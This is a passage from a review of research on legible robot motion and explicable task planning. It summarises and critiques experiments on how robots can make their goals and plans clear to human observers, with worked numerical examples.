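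The researchers then built these cues, along with an exaggerated path, into videos of a simulated arm. Thirty people watched 96 videos each and stopped a video when they thought they knew the target. The score was the fraction of the video that had passed, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. The average was 0.533 without any cues. Exaggeration alone raised it to 0.629, the worst result of any condition. Combining exaggeration with a changed grip gave 0.493, and all four cues gave 0.444, the best result.

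Kebüde and colleagues suggest that the single camera position and the lack of depth on a flat screen may have made the sideways swing hard to interpret. Their exaggerated path came from one volunteer's recorded movements and was not optimised against an observer model, so the result is stronger evidence against exaggeration as a general rule than against legible motion as Dragan and Srinivasa define it. The apparent benefit of slower movement is also uncertain, because the same answering time is a smaller fraction of a longer video.

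They also cite earlier studies with mixed results. In one, straight motions conveyed the robot's intention better than the curved motions that correspond to legible ones. Another compared several kinds of motion and found none that was best overall. Simpler motions could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot was.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested legible motion when people supervise and correct a robot. Each of 60 participants watched a real arm try 64 times to put a coloured shape into a hole of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. The arm's planned movements would have succeeded either 25% or 75% of the time, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading, with ten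 people in each of the six conditions.

The researchers expected legible motion to help people see a mistake coming and correct it earlier and more accurately. They found no evidence that corrections were earlier or more accurate. With the more competent robot, participants first intervened after an average of 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. With the less competent robot, the times were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds.

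The robot's competence had a clearer effect. Participants let 11% of the mistakes go uncorrected when the robot was usually wrong, but 3% when it was usually right. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the competent robot (10%, against 2% for the less competent one). Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

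With ten people per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of legibility. The task also gave early information little chance to help. Participants who stepped in did so late, when the arm had on average only 4 to 5% of its path left with the less competent robot and about 15% with the competent one. In half of the planned failures, the robot was set to miss every hole and put the shape down near the correct one. A swing away from the other holes can show which colour the arm is heading for, but probably not whether it will land a few centimetres off.

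### Passing a robot in a hallway

In the experiments so far, people stood or sat still while the robot moved. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 participants walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide, putting stickers on boards at the two ends and meeting a wheeled robot head-on each time. Each participant tried five versions of the robot's control program.

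All five versions kept the robot moving towards its destination without collisions, and one did nothing more. Another added a reward for making its destination clear, following the usual definition of legibility. The other three signalled which side the robot would pass on. One of these chose the side at random before each encounter and kept to it, while the other two adapted to how the person was walking.

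Signalling the destination did not help. The researchers measured how early the person and robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, with at least 0.8 metres between their centres. They were on course 1.63 and 1.16 seconds before their closest point with the adaptive methods, 1.22 seconds when the robot signalled a random side, 0.28 seconds with no signalling, and 0.08 seconds with destination signalling. The last two did not differ significantly. People also walked less smoothly with destination signalling than with any method that signalled a side, and rated that robot less competent than the adaptive versions.

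A robot coming down a hallway is obviously going to the other end, and the clearest way to show this is to drive straight, as people expect. But a pedestrian needs to know which side the robot will take. The theory of legible motion still applies as long as the candidate goals are the possibilities the observer is deciding between, in this case passing on the left or the right.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from people reading the robot's intention. A robot that moves aside early increases the expected passing distance whether or not anyone interprets the movement, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that signalling is difficult to separate from accommodating the other person. The version with the random side offers partial evidence for signalling, because it often took the side that people did not usually choose and still did better than the versions that signalled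 no side. However, the five versions did not differ significantly on the questionnaire item closest to the usual meaning of legibility, which was whether people could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was trying to go.

Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive methods still settled encounters earlier than the version with no signalling, with lead times of 2.35 and 1.78 seconds against 0.81, but participants' ratings of the robot no longer differed between these three versions. The researchers found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of signalling, though they had expected signalling to help distracted people more than attentive ones.

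### Motion, lights, speech and text

A robot can also announce what it is going to do. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people online videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, in situations such as a crosswalk or a turn. After each video, participants chose the robot's next action from six options. With no signal, they were right about 14% of the time, close to chance. Body movements such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way raised this to 44%, indicator lights to 58%, speech to 82% and written text to 88%.

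The test favoured text and speech, which stated the answer, as in "TURNING LEFT". The researchers had also mounted the display prominently and enlarged it in the videos. They had not optimised the body movements for legibility, and these were mostly postures, while the robot's route stayed the same. The study therefore shows how much better explicit signals can do when people can see or hear them and know the language, but not how they compare with legible motion.

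Body movement also made people slightly less confident than no signal did (about 4.2 against 4.7 on a 7-point scale), even though it tripled their accuracy. Someone watching a robot crouch may guess correctly that it is giving way without trusting the guess. An experiment that used confidence to measure correct inference could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about body movement. In the trust-region follow-up, by contrast, confidence and accuracy rose and fell together.

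### On video and in person

| Experiment | People | Encounter with the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa, guessing and expectation | 432 | Slowed videos of a dot, HERB or a human | Earlier correct guesses from legible motion; small effect |
| Dragan and Srinivasa, trust region | 297, then 90 | Videos of a dot | Best at β = 40; beyond that no gain, and more belief in "neither" |
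| Dragan and colleagues | 18 | Working side by side | 33% less coordination time than with predictable motion; small or no saving in task time |
| Kebüde and colleagues | 30 | Videos of a simulated arm | Exaggeration alone made guesses worse |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | Guiding a real arm by hand | No detectable effect on the timing or accuracy of corrections |
| Goyal and colleagues | 45 and 45 | Walking past a real robot | Signalling a side helped; signalling a destination did not |
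| Cohen and colleagues | 210 | Videos of a four-legged robot | Body movement better than no signal; text and speech better still |

Legible motion helped most clearly when the observer had to choose between a few known goals, the direct movement left the goal ambiguous, and knowing the goal early was useful. The ambiguous tea order met all three conditions. The first tea order was not ambiguous, and in the hallway there was no doubt about the destination. In the correction task, people mostly waited until the movement was nearly over.

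Most participants guessed the robot's goal from videos. Only one of the three experiments with a physical robot, the tea-order study, timed how soon people recognised which object an arm was reaching for, so the direct evidence that legible motion speeds up this inference in person comes from 18 people. Nearly all of them were faster with legible motion, which strengthens the finding despite the small sample, but the study took place in a laboratory with one robot and one ambiguous arrangement of cups.

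Results from video may not carry over to a physical robot. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, showed 100 people online and 139 museum visitors the same robot messages, conveyed either by lights alone or by a combination of speech, gestures and gaze. The museum visitors found the messages harder to interpret, especially the lights, and were less confident about what they meant. The two groups came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap. The study did not test legible motion.

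Video could also make legible motion look less useful than it is. A flat image hides depth, which may be why the exaggerated reaches of the simulated arm misled people. Someone who only has to press a key also gains nothing from knowing the goal early. None of these experiments compared how soon people recognised the goal of the same arm movement on video and in person, so it is unknown whether they recognise it sooner on video or in person, or by how much.

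## What happens when the robot misjudges its observer?

A legible path is clear to the observer the designers modelled, but the real observer may differ from that model. She may expect a different kind of movement, or sit where she cannot see the arm swing out. She may be wrong about what the robot can do, or consider goals that the designers left out. Researchers have worked on all of these problems, mostly one at a time.

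### Learning what the observer expects

Designers usually guess the cost function C, which stands for the movement that the observer expects. Five people each described a different path for HERB, so this guess can be far off. In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) propose learning the observer model from people's guesses about the robot's goal instead. Researchers who test legible motion already show people movements and ask them to name the goal. If 70 viewers out of 100 name the plate and 30 name the bottle, a good observer model should return 0.7 and 0.3 for that movement.

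SLOT-V is a neural network that takes one point on the path and one candidate goal and returns a number, which is higher if passing through that point suggests that goal. Adding up these numbers along the path gives each goal a total, and a standard formula turns the totals into probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make its probabilities match the labels. Because the network's only input is the hand's position relative to one goal at a time, it can handle objects in new places and scenes with a different number of objects.

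Wallkötter and colleagues tested SLOT-V in simulation, with an arm reaching for cubes on a desk. They trained it on 100,000 random paths from 250 scenes. The labels came from four scores that other researchers had written by hand, including the 2013 legibility score, rather than from human observers. SLOT-V reproduced the 2013 score with 94% accuracy on the training paths, about 90% when the cubes were in new positions and 92% when the number of cubes was new. It can therefore imitate existing observer models, but the experiment does not show whether it would correct their mistakes, since its labels contained the same mistakes.

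SLOT-V needed about 10,000 labelled paths to reach 80% accuracy, and the rival method needed roughly ten times as many. Wallkötter and colleagues consider even 10,000 too many for people to label by hand. If ten people judged each path, they would have to make 100,000 guesses. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit formula and learning only some of its parameters, because engineers can prove more about the safety of a formula than of a network. This approach should also require less data.

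### What the observer can see

The 2013 planner assumes that the observer always knows the arm's exact position. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa dropped this assumption in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016). Their method projects the path and the objects onto the flat image the observer would see from her seat, and calculates the expected cost within that image. The rest of the legibility calculation stays the same.

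Suppose the robot is again reaching for the plate at (1, 4), with the bottle at (−1, 4), and the person sits at the end of the table, to the robot's left, looking across it at an angle of 9 degrees. From there, the plate is almost directly behind the bottle. The objects are 2 units apart, but in her view (ignoring perspective) the plate appears only about 0.31 units higher than the bottle. The swing through (1.5, 2) gives the plate a probability of 0.76 for someone looking down from above, but only 0.51 for her. If the hand instead rises 1.5 units above the direct path at that point, the plate's probability is 0.55, because something higher up in a flat image looks further away. No path can raise the plate's probability above 0.58 for her.

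The optimiser of Nikolaidis and colleagues found the same upward exaggeration for a side view. To test it, they showed people online a video of a moving dot, pausing it three times to ask them to guess the dot's goal and rate their confidence. Across 196 responses, the path planned for the viewers' actual position scored higher than an equally efficient path planned for an all-seeing observer (p = 0.040). Scores for both paths fell at the last pause, as the dot came down towards its target. Several viewers wrote that it seemed to be changing goals, because they had read its upward movement as moving away from them and so read its descent as coming back.

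Another 278 responses concerned a simulated seven-jointed arm, seen from the side or at an angle. Viewers guessed correctly 44% of the time when the planner had allowed for their viewpoint and 20% when it had not. If they were choosing between two objects, as in the paper's other scenes, random guessing would have given 50%. In that case the ordinary legible path misled most viewers, and the path adjusted for viewpoint only raised accuracy to about chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the arm's movement may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

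They also modelled what happens when something hides the arm for part of its movement. While the hand is out of sight, the observer knows where it disappeared and how long ago, so the model spreads its probability over the places the hand could have reached by then. Nothing the robot does in the hidden stretch affects her conclusion, so the planner takes a straighter path there and keeps the detour for the parts she can see. Once the hand reappears, the formula gives the same probabilities as if she had seen everything, because it uses only the hand's current position.

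In the experiment on this, the dot crossed a hidden area with a small window in it. The planner that accounted for the hidden area sent the dot through the window, and the other planner's path missed it. The path through the window scored higher in 94 responses (p = 0.010). Almost all the difference came from the middle pause. After the dot emerged, viewers of both paths were about equally accurate and confident, as the model predicts.

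### Several people watching at once

When several people watch the robot, they sit in different places, and any of them may be the goal of its movement. In Faria, Silva and colleagues' *Me and You Together* (2017), a two-armed robot poured water for 33 people in groups of three. It chose the next cup at random, and the participants had to work out whose turn it was from its movement. Those who thought it was coming to them were supposed to help it, and the others to move their cups away.

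Each group did one round with direct, predictable movements, one with wide, legible movements, and one in which the robot chose between the two. The robot swung wide when the other cups were all on one side of its target, and reached directly when cups closely surrounded the target or only one person was left to serve. In earlier trials, wide movements had confused people more than direct ones when the cups were less than 50 cm apart.

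| Type of motion | Median time to realise "it is coming to me" | Median time to realise "it is going to someone else" | Movements that people misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 of 33 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 of 33 |
| Chosen by the robot | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | 0 of 33 |

The robot that chose its type of motion was reliably faster to read than either of the others. Legible and predictable motion did not differ significantly from each other on either time. (For the second time the paper prints p = 0.77, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.08, so legible motion may well have helped the people who were not being served.)

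The researchers taught the robot the wide reach by guiding its arm by hand. Like the result for Kebüde and colleagues' exaggerated path, this result is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed rule of exaggeration than against optimised legible motion.

*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) presents a planner for robots that drive through a restaurant. The planner predicts the path an ordinary planner would take to each person the robot might be serving. It then looks for a path whose direction of travel resembles the prediction for the actual customer and differs from the others. It counts only the stretches within the customer's field of view, which it assumes is 120 degrees wide, and adds a penalty that steers the robot into view. It replans as people move.

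The researchers showed 132 people online videos of a simulated robot, filmed from the seat of the customer or of someone else in the restaurant, and asked whom it was approaching. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to early answers, the legible planner scored between 0.75 and 0.85 (the confidence interval), and the ordinary planner between 0.5 and 0.6. The advantage came from the first half of the path, and by the third quarter the two planners did about equally well. The published scores combine both seats, so it is unclear whether bystanders benefited as much as customers. According to Amirian and colleagues, an earlier study of restaurant robots found that a path tailored to one observer could make other people's guesses worse. They also ran the planner on a real robot but did not ask people to judge it.

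### What the observer thinks the robot can do

An observer who can see everything may still misread a robot because she is wrong about its situation. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a scout robot that searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map outside. The robot has detected obstacles that her map does not show, and she assumes it can move freely and might be heading for any room. The robot's most efficient route winds around obstacles, so on her map it may seem to be going towards a different room. The robot instead picks a less efficient route across some of the difficult ground, which keeps clear of the other rooms and makes its destination obvious on her map.

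To do this, the robot needs what psychologists call a second-order theory of mind. The commander's belief that the robot is going to room 3 is first-order, and the robot's belief that the commander believes this is second-order. Although the paper is dated 2026, the work is about five years old. Persiani's doctoral thesis, *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (2022), lists it as a 2021 workshop paper, and the paper's newest references are from 2020.

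Persiani and Hellström work with whole plans, written in the standard language that most general-purpose planning programs accept. For each candidate goal, they calculate how well the observed actions fit an efficient plan:

R = cost of the cheapest plan ÷ cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions

R is 1 if the actions fit a lowest-cost plan for the goal, and 0.5 if they double the cost. The likelihood of the actions is proportional to exp(R/τ), where τ sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency. The goal-inference formula for motion uses the same idea, but with a difference of costs instead of a ratio.

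The robot first finds many plans that reach its goal, using its own knowledge of the world. It translates each plan into the observer's picture of the world and calculates there how probable its true goal would seem after each step. It chooses the plan with the best average, minus a penalty for length. The robot's own model therefore determines which plans are possible and what they cost, while its model of the commander determines what they communicate. (Planners that aim for explicable behaviour use a similar pair of models, as the next section explains.)

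Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten planning problems from each of nine standard sets, with four candidate goals per problem. The table gives some of their results for an observer who sees every action. All the numbers are relative to the shortest plan, so 2 means twice as legible or twice as long.

| Problem set | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, penalty of 0.01 | Length, penalty of 0.01 |
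|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The extra plan length needed for legibility varies widely. On the campus problems, plans became about a third more legible and a tenth longer, while on the grid they became a third longer with almost no gain in legibility. Persiani and Hellström write that it was always possible to gain legibility by making plans longer, but their results for intrusion detection show no gain when the observer sees every action. In blocks-world and logistics, the robot could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions, much as an optimiser without a trust region keeps pushing an arm sideways. A penalty on plan length limits this as the trust region does for the arm,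 and a penalty of 0.1 removed nearly all the gains.

They also simulated observers who miss some of the actions and details. When the observer missed 80% of them, the gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection. They suspect that the effect depends on whether the actions are specific to particular goals, and conclude that it is hard to predict in advance.

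The benchmark used no human participants, and its simulated observer always matched the robot's assumptions exactly. It therefore measures what the robot gives up to be legible when its model of the observer is right, but not how much legibility suffers when that model is wrong. Real observers may also have beliefs that are difficult to anticipate. Thellman and de Graaf report in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that people interpret robots partly by attributing to them beliefs about other people's beliefs, which most robots probably do not have. The commander, for instance, might assume that the robot knows her map is out of date.

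### When the goal belongs to the person

Some robots have no goal of their own to show. In shared autonomy, a person with a motor impairment steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot works out which object she wants and helps move the arm there. She doesn't know whether the robot has identified the right one. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, help towards either one feels the same, so she keeps steering to be safe.

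In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot moves to reveal its belief about the person's goal. For each small movement it could make, it estimates how likely a user would be to steer that way if they wanted the inferred object, and how likely if they wanted the alternative most easily confused with it. It prefers movements for which the first likelihood is high relative to the second, provided that they also bring the arm closer to the inferred object. The robot takes more control when it is confident and near the object, and takes over completely if the user lets go of the joystick.

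Twenty people tried this in a two-dimensional simulation with two objects close together. Halfway through each attempt, the researchers asked which object the robot thought they wanted. Participants were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, 96% with moderately legible assistance and 99% with strongly legible assistance. The strong version did not improve ratings of collaboration further, and some participants found it too assertive. In a test with a real arm and 15 people, legible assistance reduced the effort users put into the joystick by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%.

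If the robot shows its belief, this could also help the person notice when it has misjudged her. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, but warn that if the robot is confident and wrong, a legible movement with a lot of control behind it makes the mistake easier to see but also harder to resist.

### Goals that are missing from the list

All of these methods start from a list of candidate goals. The hallway study showed that this list can contain the wrong kind of goal. Legibot's list contains only the people its camera detects, so it leaves out the kitchen and any customer hidden behind a pillar.

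A legible movement can mislead if the designers leave out a goal that the observer considers. Suppose the robot is reaching for the plate, and the person has noticed a jug at (3, 4) that the designers ignored. The robot swings its hand through (1.5, 2) to signal its goal, but that point is halfway along the straight line to the jug. With three equally likely goals, a person looking from above would give the jug a probability of 0.54 at that point and the plate only 0.35. If the robot had reached directly for the plate, the person would have given the plate 0.41.

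The error is harder to detect if the missing goal is the one the robot is pursuing. Suppose the robot is reaching for the jug, but the designers believe it is reaching for the plate and score its path against only the plate and the bottle. The hand goes straight to the jug. Halfway there, the formula gives the plate a probability of 0.76, which is more than the 0.61 it would get from a direct reach for the plate. When the gripper closes on the jug, the plate's probability is 0.88, the same as when the gripper is on the plate.

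The score cannot reflect the mistake, because it gives the jug no probability. If the designers wrote the robot's goal themselves, they can make sure it is on the list. For goals they don't know about, they could add an entry for "something else". But the formula would then need the probability of each movement under that entry, which cannot be calculated because a goal that nobody has described has no defined cost.

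## How does a robot choose a plan that people will find sensible?

Most of the observers discussed so far had to work out the robot's goal. In explicable planning, the observer usually knows the goal already, often because she set it, but may still find the robot's way of reaching it bizarre. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) imagine a robot that has to darken a bright room. It could lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot can barely move around the room, breaking the bulbs may be its easiest plan, but it will look like vandalism to a person who doesn't know about this limitation.

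### One robot, two models

The robot plans with its own model, M_R, while the person has a model of the robot, M_H. The person assumes M_H is accurate, but as *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) points out, it can differ from M_R in the actions, the starting state and even the goal.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, call a plan π explicable if it meets two conditions:

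1. π reaches the goal in M_R.
2. C(π, M_H) ≈ C*(M_H)

C(π, M_H) is the plan's cost in the person's model, and C*(M_H) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The plan therefore has to work for the robot and look nearly optimal to the person.

Take again the robot whose protruding arm keeps it from driving straight through the near door to the kitchen. The person ignores the arm, so in her model the near door costs 6 and the far door costs 10. The plan she expects fails the first condition. Suppose that three others remain:

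| Plan | Cost to the robot | Cost in the person's model | Distance from the expected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far door | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Near door, stopping to fold the arm | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Near door, arm folded all the way | 15 | 6 | 0 |

The distance here is a plan's extra cost in the person's model. The plan that looks best to her has the highest cost for the robot because driving with a folded arm strains its motors. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) note in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* that M_H may recommend plans that are impossible for the robot or have far too high a cost, so it can guide the planner but cannot replace M_R.

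Zhang and colleagues choose the plan with the lowest value of

cost to the robot + α × distance from the expected plan

The weight α is the most extra cost the robot should accept to bring its plan one unit closer to what the person expects. The totals for the three plans are 10 + 4α, 12 + α and 15. The robot takes the far door if α is below 2/3, stops at the near door to fold its arm if α is between 2/3 and 3, and keeps its arm folded all the way if α is above 3. Stopping at the near door brings the plan three units closer to what the person expects for two units of extra cost, or 2/3 per unit, and removing the last unit of difference adds a further cost of 3.

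Choosing plans by a weighted sum of cost and distance can rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose a fourth plan had a cost of 14 and a distance of 0.5. It would score better than stopping at the door only if α were above 4, and better than keeping the arm folded throughout only if α were below 2, so no value of α selects it. A designer who asked for the closest plan that costs at most 14 would get it.

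### Learning from people's labels

Zhang and colleagues thought M_H was too deeply hidden to write down, so they learned its effects from labelled plans. They assume that an observer makes sense of a plan by asking what each action is for. In one of their examples, a rover on a grid has to put a box in a store and observe two locations. When it drives to the box and loads it, the observer labels both actions "collect". She expects it to go to the store next, but it drives off in another direction, which she can still explain as part of "observe". Then it turns round and drives back, which she can't explain, so she leaves that action unlabelled. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label.

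The researchers used labelled plans to train a conditional random field, a statistical model that predicts a whole sequence of labels and lets each one depend on its neighbours. The model estimates how people would label a new plan. A planner can use this estimate to choose between finished plans, or throughout its search to avoid actions that people could not explain.

In simulation, the rover also had to visit up to six places that the imagined observer knew nothing about, so its routes looked erratic. A script supplied the labels. Planning with the learned model made the routes easier to explain. Zhang and colleagues report that one version of the planner took about 10% more steps, but their averages for six trials show increases of between 0.4% and 12%, or about 6.5% overall.

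They then had a real robot build towers from blocks that looked alike, although some were heavy and took more effort to lift. In one test, the robot's least-effort plan left a heavy block in place and put two light ones on top. The explicable plan took fewer actions but moved the heavy block. Thirteen people watched videos of both kinds of plan for eight towers. They found a purpose for 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the least-effort ones, and rated the plans' comprehensibility 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10 (p < 0.001). The researchers had chosen towers for which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the gap does not show how often an ordinary planner would puzzle people.

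### Learning a distance from the expected plan

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that in many settings, such as factories and households, people have clear expectations about how to do a task, and designers can write M_H from them. For a simulated autonomous car, they asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about how it should behave and built the majority's answers into M_H. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. The drivers split 11 to 9 on two other questions, which the researchers left out of the model. People therefore do not share a single M_H even for driving.

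Once M_H, the model people have of the robot, is written down, a program can find the optimal plans in it and measure how far the robot's plan is from the closest one. Kulkarni and colleagues use three measures, which compare the sets of actions in the two plans, the links by which one action makes the next possible, and the state of the world after each step. Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes and only then signals, whereas the expected plan has it signal first. Both plans contain the same actions, so the distance between their sets of actions is zero, and the planner needs a measure that is sensitive to order to detect the problem.

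To relate these measures to human judgement, the researchers had the drivers mark each action in 40 plans as explicable or not. A learning program then fitted a function that predicts the share of explicable actions in a plan from the three distances. The function accounted for 90% of the variation in that share for the car and 75% for a second task, in which a robot delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices.

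Searching with this function is harder than searching for the lowest-cost plan. A plan's cost only grows as the plan gets longer, but the share of explicable actions can rise or fall with each new step. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left, parks and then switches on its left indicator, a plan that looks fine until its last action. Their method, *reconciliation search*, therefore keeps searching after it finds a plan that reaches the goal, looking for better scores among the loop-free plans below a cost limit.

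Ten people judged the car's plans for 13 new problems and gave the explicable plan a higher score than a lowest-cost plan every time. In six problems the explicable plan was one of several tied for the lowest cost, and an ordinary planner might have chosen any of them, so acting as people expect can sometimes add no cost. In the delivery task, nine people judged plans for eight problems and again preferred the explicable ones. In the lowest-cost plans, the robot carried a drink on the same tray as an electronic device, while in the explicable plans it made separate trips at a higher cost.

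These experiments show that people can make more sense of explicable plans. The participants only watched or read the plans, so the results do not show whether they would work better beside a robot that used such plans.

### Telling the person instead

A robot can also keep its own best plan and correct the person's model, which is called *model reconciliation*. The robot tells the person facts about itself or its surroundings, chosen so that the plan becomes optimal in her updated model.

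To justify the far door, the robot could tell the person that it has to fold its arm to fit through the near one. If she thinks that folding has a cost of 1, the near door still has a total cost of only 7 in her model, and the far door still looks wasteful. The robot also has to tell her the cost of driving with a folded arm. These two facts together are a *minimally complete explanation*, the smallest set that makes the plan optimal in her model. The robot could list every difference between the two models, but many of them would be irrelevant to the choice of door. Even after a minimal explanation, what the robot tells her about a later plan can make the earlier one look suboptimal again.

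Explaining and conforming both have a cost, and Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 algorithm, MEGA, weighs them against each other. It chooses a plan and an explanation together by minimising

number of facts told + α × extra cost to the robot

In this formula, a higher α makes the robot explain more and conform less, the reverse of its effect in Zhang and colleagues' formula. Taking the far door requires explaining two facts and adds no cost, for a total of 2. Stopping to fold the arm requires explaining one fact, that the arm must be folded, and adds a cost of 2, for a total of 1 + 2α. Keeping the arm folded all the way requires no explanation but adds a cost of 5, for a total of 5α. The robot therefore keeps the arm folded all the way if α is below 1/3, stops at the near door to fold it and explains one fact if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and takes the far door and explains both facts if α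 is above 1/2.

Sometimes even the most explicable plan needs an explanation. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' examples, a robot explores a damaged building for a commander who has an old map. Rubble blocks the route she expects. The robot can clear other rubble and take a similar route, which it can explain with one correction to her map. It can also go through a gap in a collapsed wall, which is more efficient but takes three corrections to explain.

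MEGA searches through possible versions of the person's model, and each version is a separate planning problem. On six test problems, it took between 1 and 45 seconds when the two models differed in two facts. With ten differences, it took between 53 seconds and an hour and a half.

### Do people accept explanations of this kind?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea in the damaged-building setting in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018). In one study, 22 participants took the robot's role and explained its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. Those who only had to show that the route was correct and optimal tended to mark every difference. Those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Many participants thought the corrections were necessary but were less sure they were sufficient,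 and some added notes comparing the route with alternatives that looked more efficient.

The 2017 paper also reports the other study, in which 27 participants played the commander. They saw a route on their own map and earned points for judging correctly whether it was the best one. They could ask for an explanation, but lost a few points for doing so. Participants who asked for one usually judged the route correctly.

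As the theory predicts, participants asked for explanations much less often when the robot's plan was optimal on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which included a large penalty for accepting an impossible route, and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route in one's head. Because of that difficulty, a person may not notice that a plan is optimal in their own model.

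| Type of plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of facts in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable plan | 16 | none |

Conforming completely to people's expectations nearly tripled the robot's plan cost, though the comparison is rough because the three kinds of plan did not all come from the same maps. The compromise needed shorter explanations, but participants asked for an explanation about as often as they did for the robot's own best plan, because the compromise still looked suboptimal on their maps.

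A robot that explains its plan also has to decide what to mention first. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) had ten people guess a warehouse robot's goal as it described its plan one step at a time. When the robot began with the steps that best distinguished its goal from the alternatives, such as picking up particular objects, people were right 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan. When it described the steps in the order it would carry them out, people needed to hear almost the whole plan to guess as accurately.

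### When expectations change along the way

The explicable planners described so far treat M_H as fixed while the robot acts, but people learn from what they see. Some participants in the map-marking study left out corrections that a teammate would discover anyway by watching the robot drive through a corridor she had thought was blocked.

Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, build this learning into the planner. They list the features of the robot that the person might be wrong about. If there are four such features, and she may or may not know about each, there are 16 possible versions of M_H. The planner keeps a probability for each version and, after every action, raises the probability of those in which the action makes sense. It then scores the next action by how well it fits what she would expect by then, so a surprising first step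 can make later steps look sensible.

In one example, a robot collects valuables from a burning building while a person supervises. She expects it to take the shortest route, which runs along a corridor near the fire. The robot is sensitive to heat, and its optimal plan avoids this corridor but later uses a short passage that is also close to the fire. This would confuse her, because the robot has just shown that it avoids fire. The *active explicable plan* avoids both the corridor and the passage. It is slightly worse for the robot than the optimal plan, but after seeing the first detour she would expect the second.

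Hanni and Zhang tested the method online with 60 people, each of whom followed the schedule of a taxi picking up four guests. Distant guests paid double. Participants heard that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was heavy. The taxi's cheapest plan had a payoff of 5.2 and left people with mixed beliefs about the traffic. The ordinary explicable plan went to all the distant guests, as people would expect if traffic were light. It lost money, with a payoff of −2.4, and participants still believed that traffic was light. The active explicable plan went to one distant guest and then to three close ones. Its payoff was 4.2, and participants concluded that traffic was heavy.

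The demonstration is clear, but it covers only one scenario, with 20 people per plan and a single fact for them to learn. On four test problems with blocks, the active plan had the same cost as the lowest-cost plan every time, so there was little to trade off. The method also depends on a complete list of what the person might be wrong about, much as legible motion depends on a complete list of candidate goals.

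### Keeping explicable plans safe

In the burning building, explicability can also conflict with safety. If the planner treats heat damage as just another cost, a high enough α will send the robot down the corridor near the fire, because the supervisor's model doesn't include the heat and she expects the robot to go that way. She would not want this if she knew about the heat.

Limiting the risk of harm is safer than weighing it against explicability. Reconciliation search already considers only plans below a cost limit, but that cost combines danger with time and effort, so a quick but dangerous plan may pass. A designer could set a separate limit on the risk of harm and apply it before comparing plans for explicability. For example, if keeping the arm folded all the way gave the robot a 2% chance of dropping the bottle and the designer allowed only 1%, the planner would reject that plan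 for any value of α.

Such a limit is only as good as the model used to calculate the risk, and the robot's model is not always the better one. In Kulkarni and colleagues' delivery task, M_H assigned a high cost to carrying a drink beside electronic equipment, while the robot's model treated the shared tray as the lower-cost option. A limit calculated from the robot's model would have allowed the risk of a spill, which the robot avoided by conforming to people's expectations.

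### What the person does not learn

When the robot conforms, M_R and M_H stay different. Kulkarni and colleagues say that their method doesn't communicate the differences. They see advantages in this, because explanations take up attention that a person in a critical mission may not have to spare, and sometimes communication is impossible. But a person who has watched the robot take the near door every day still doesn't know that its arm is a problem. She may send it through that door in a hurry with something fragile, or buy a second robot for a building with narrower doors.

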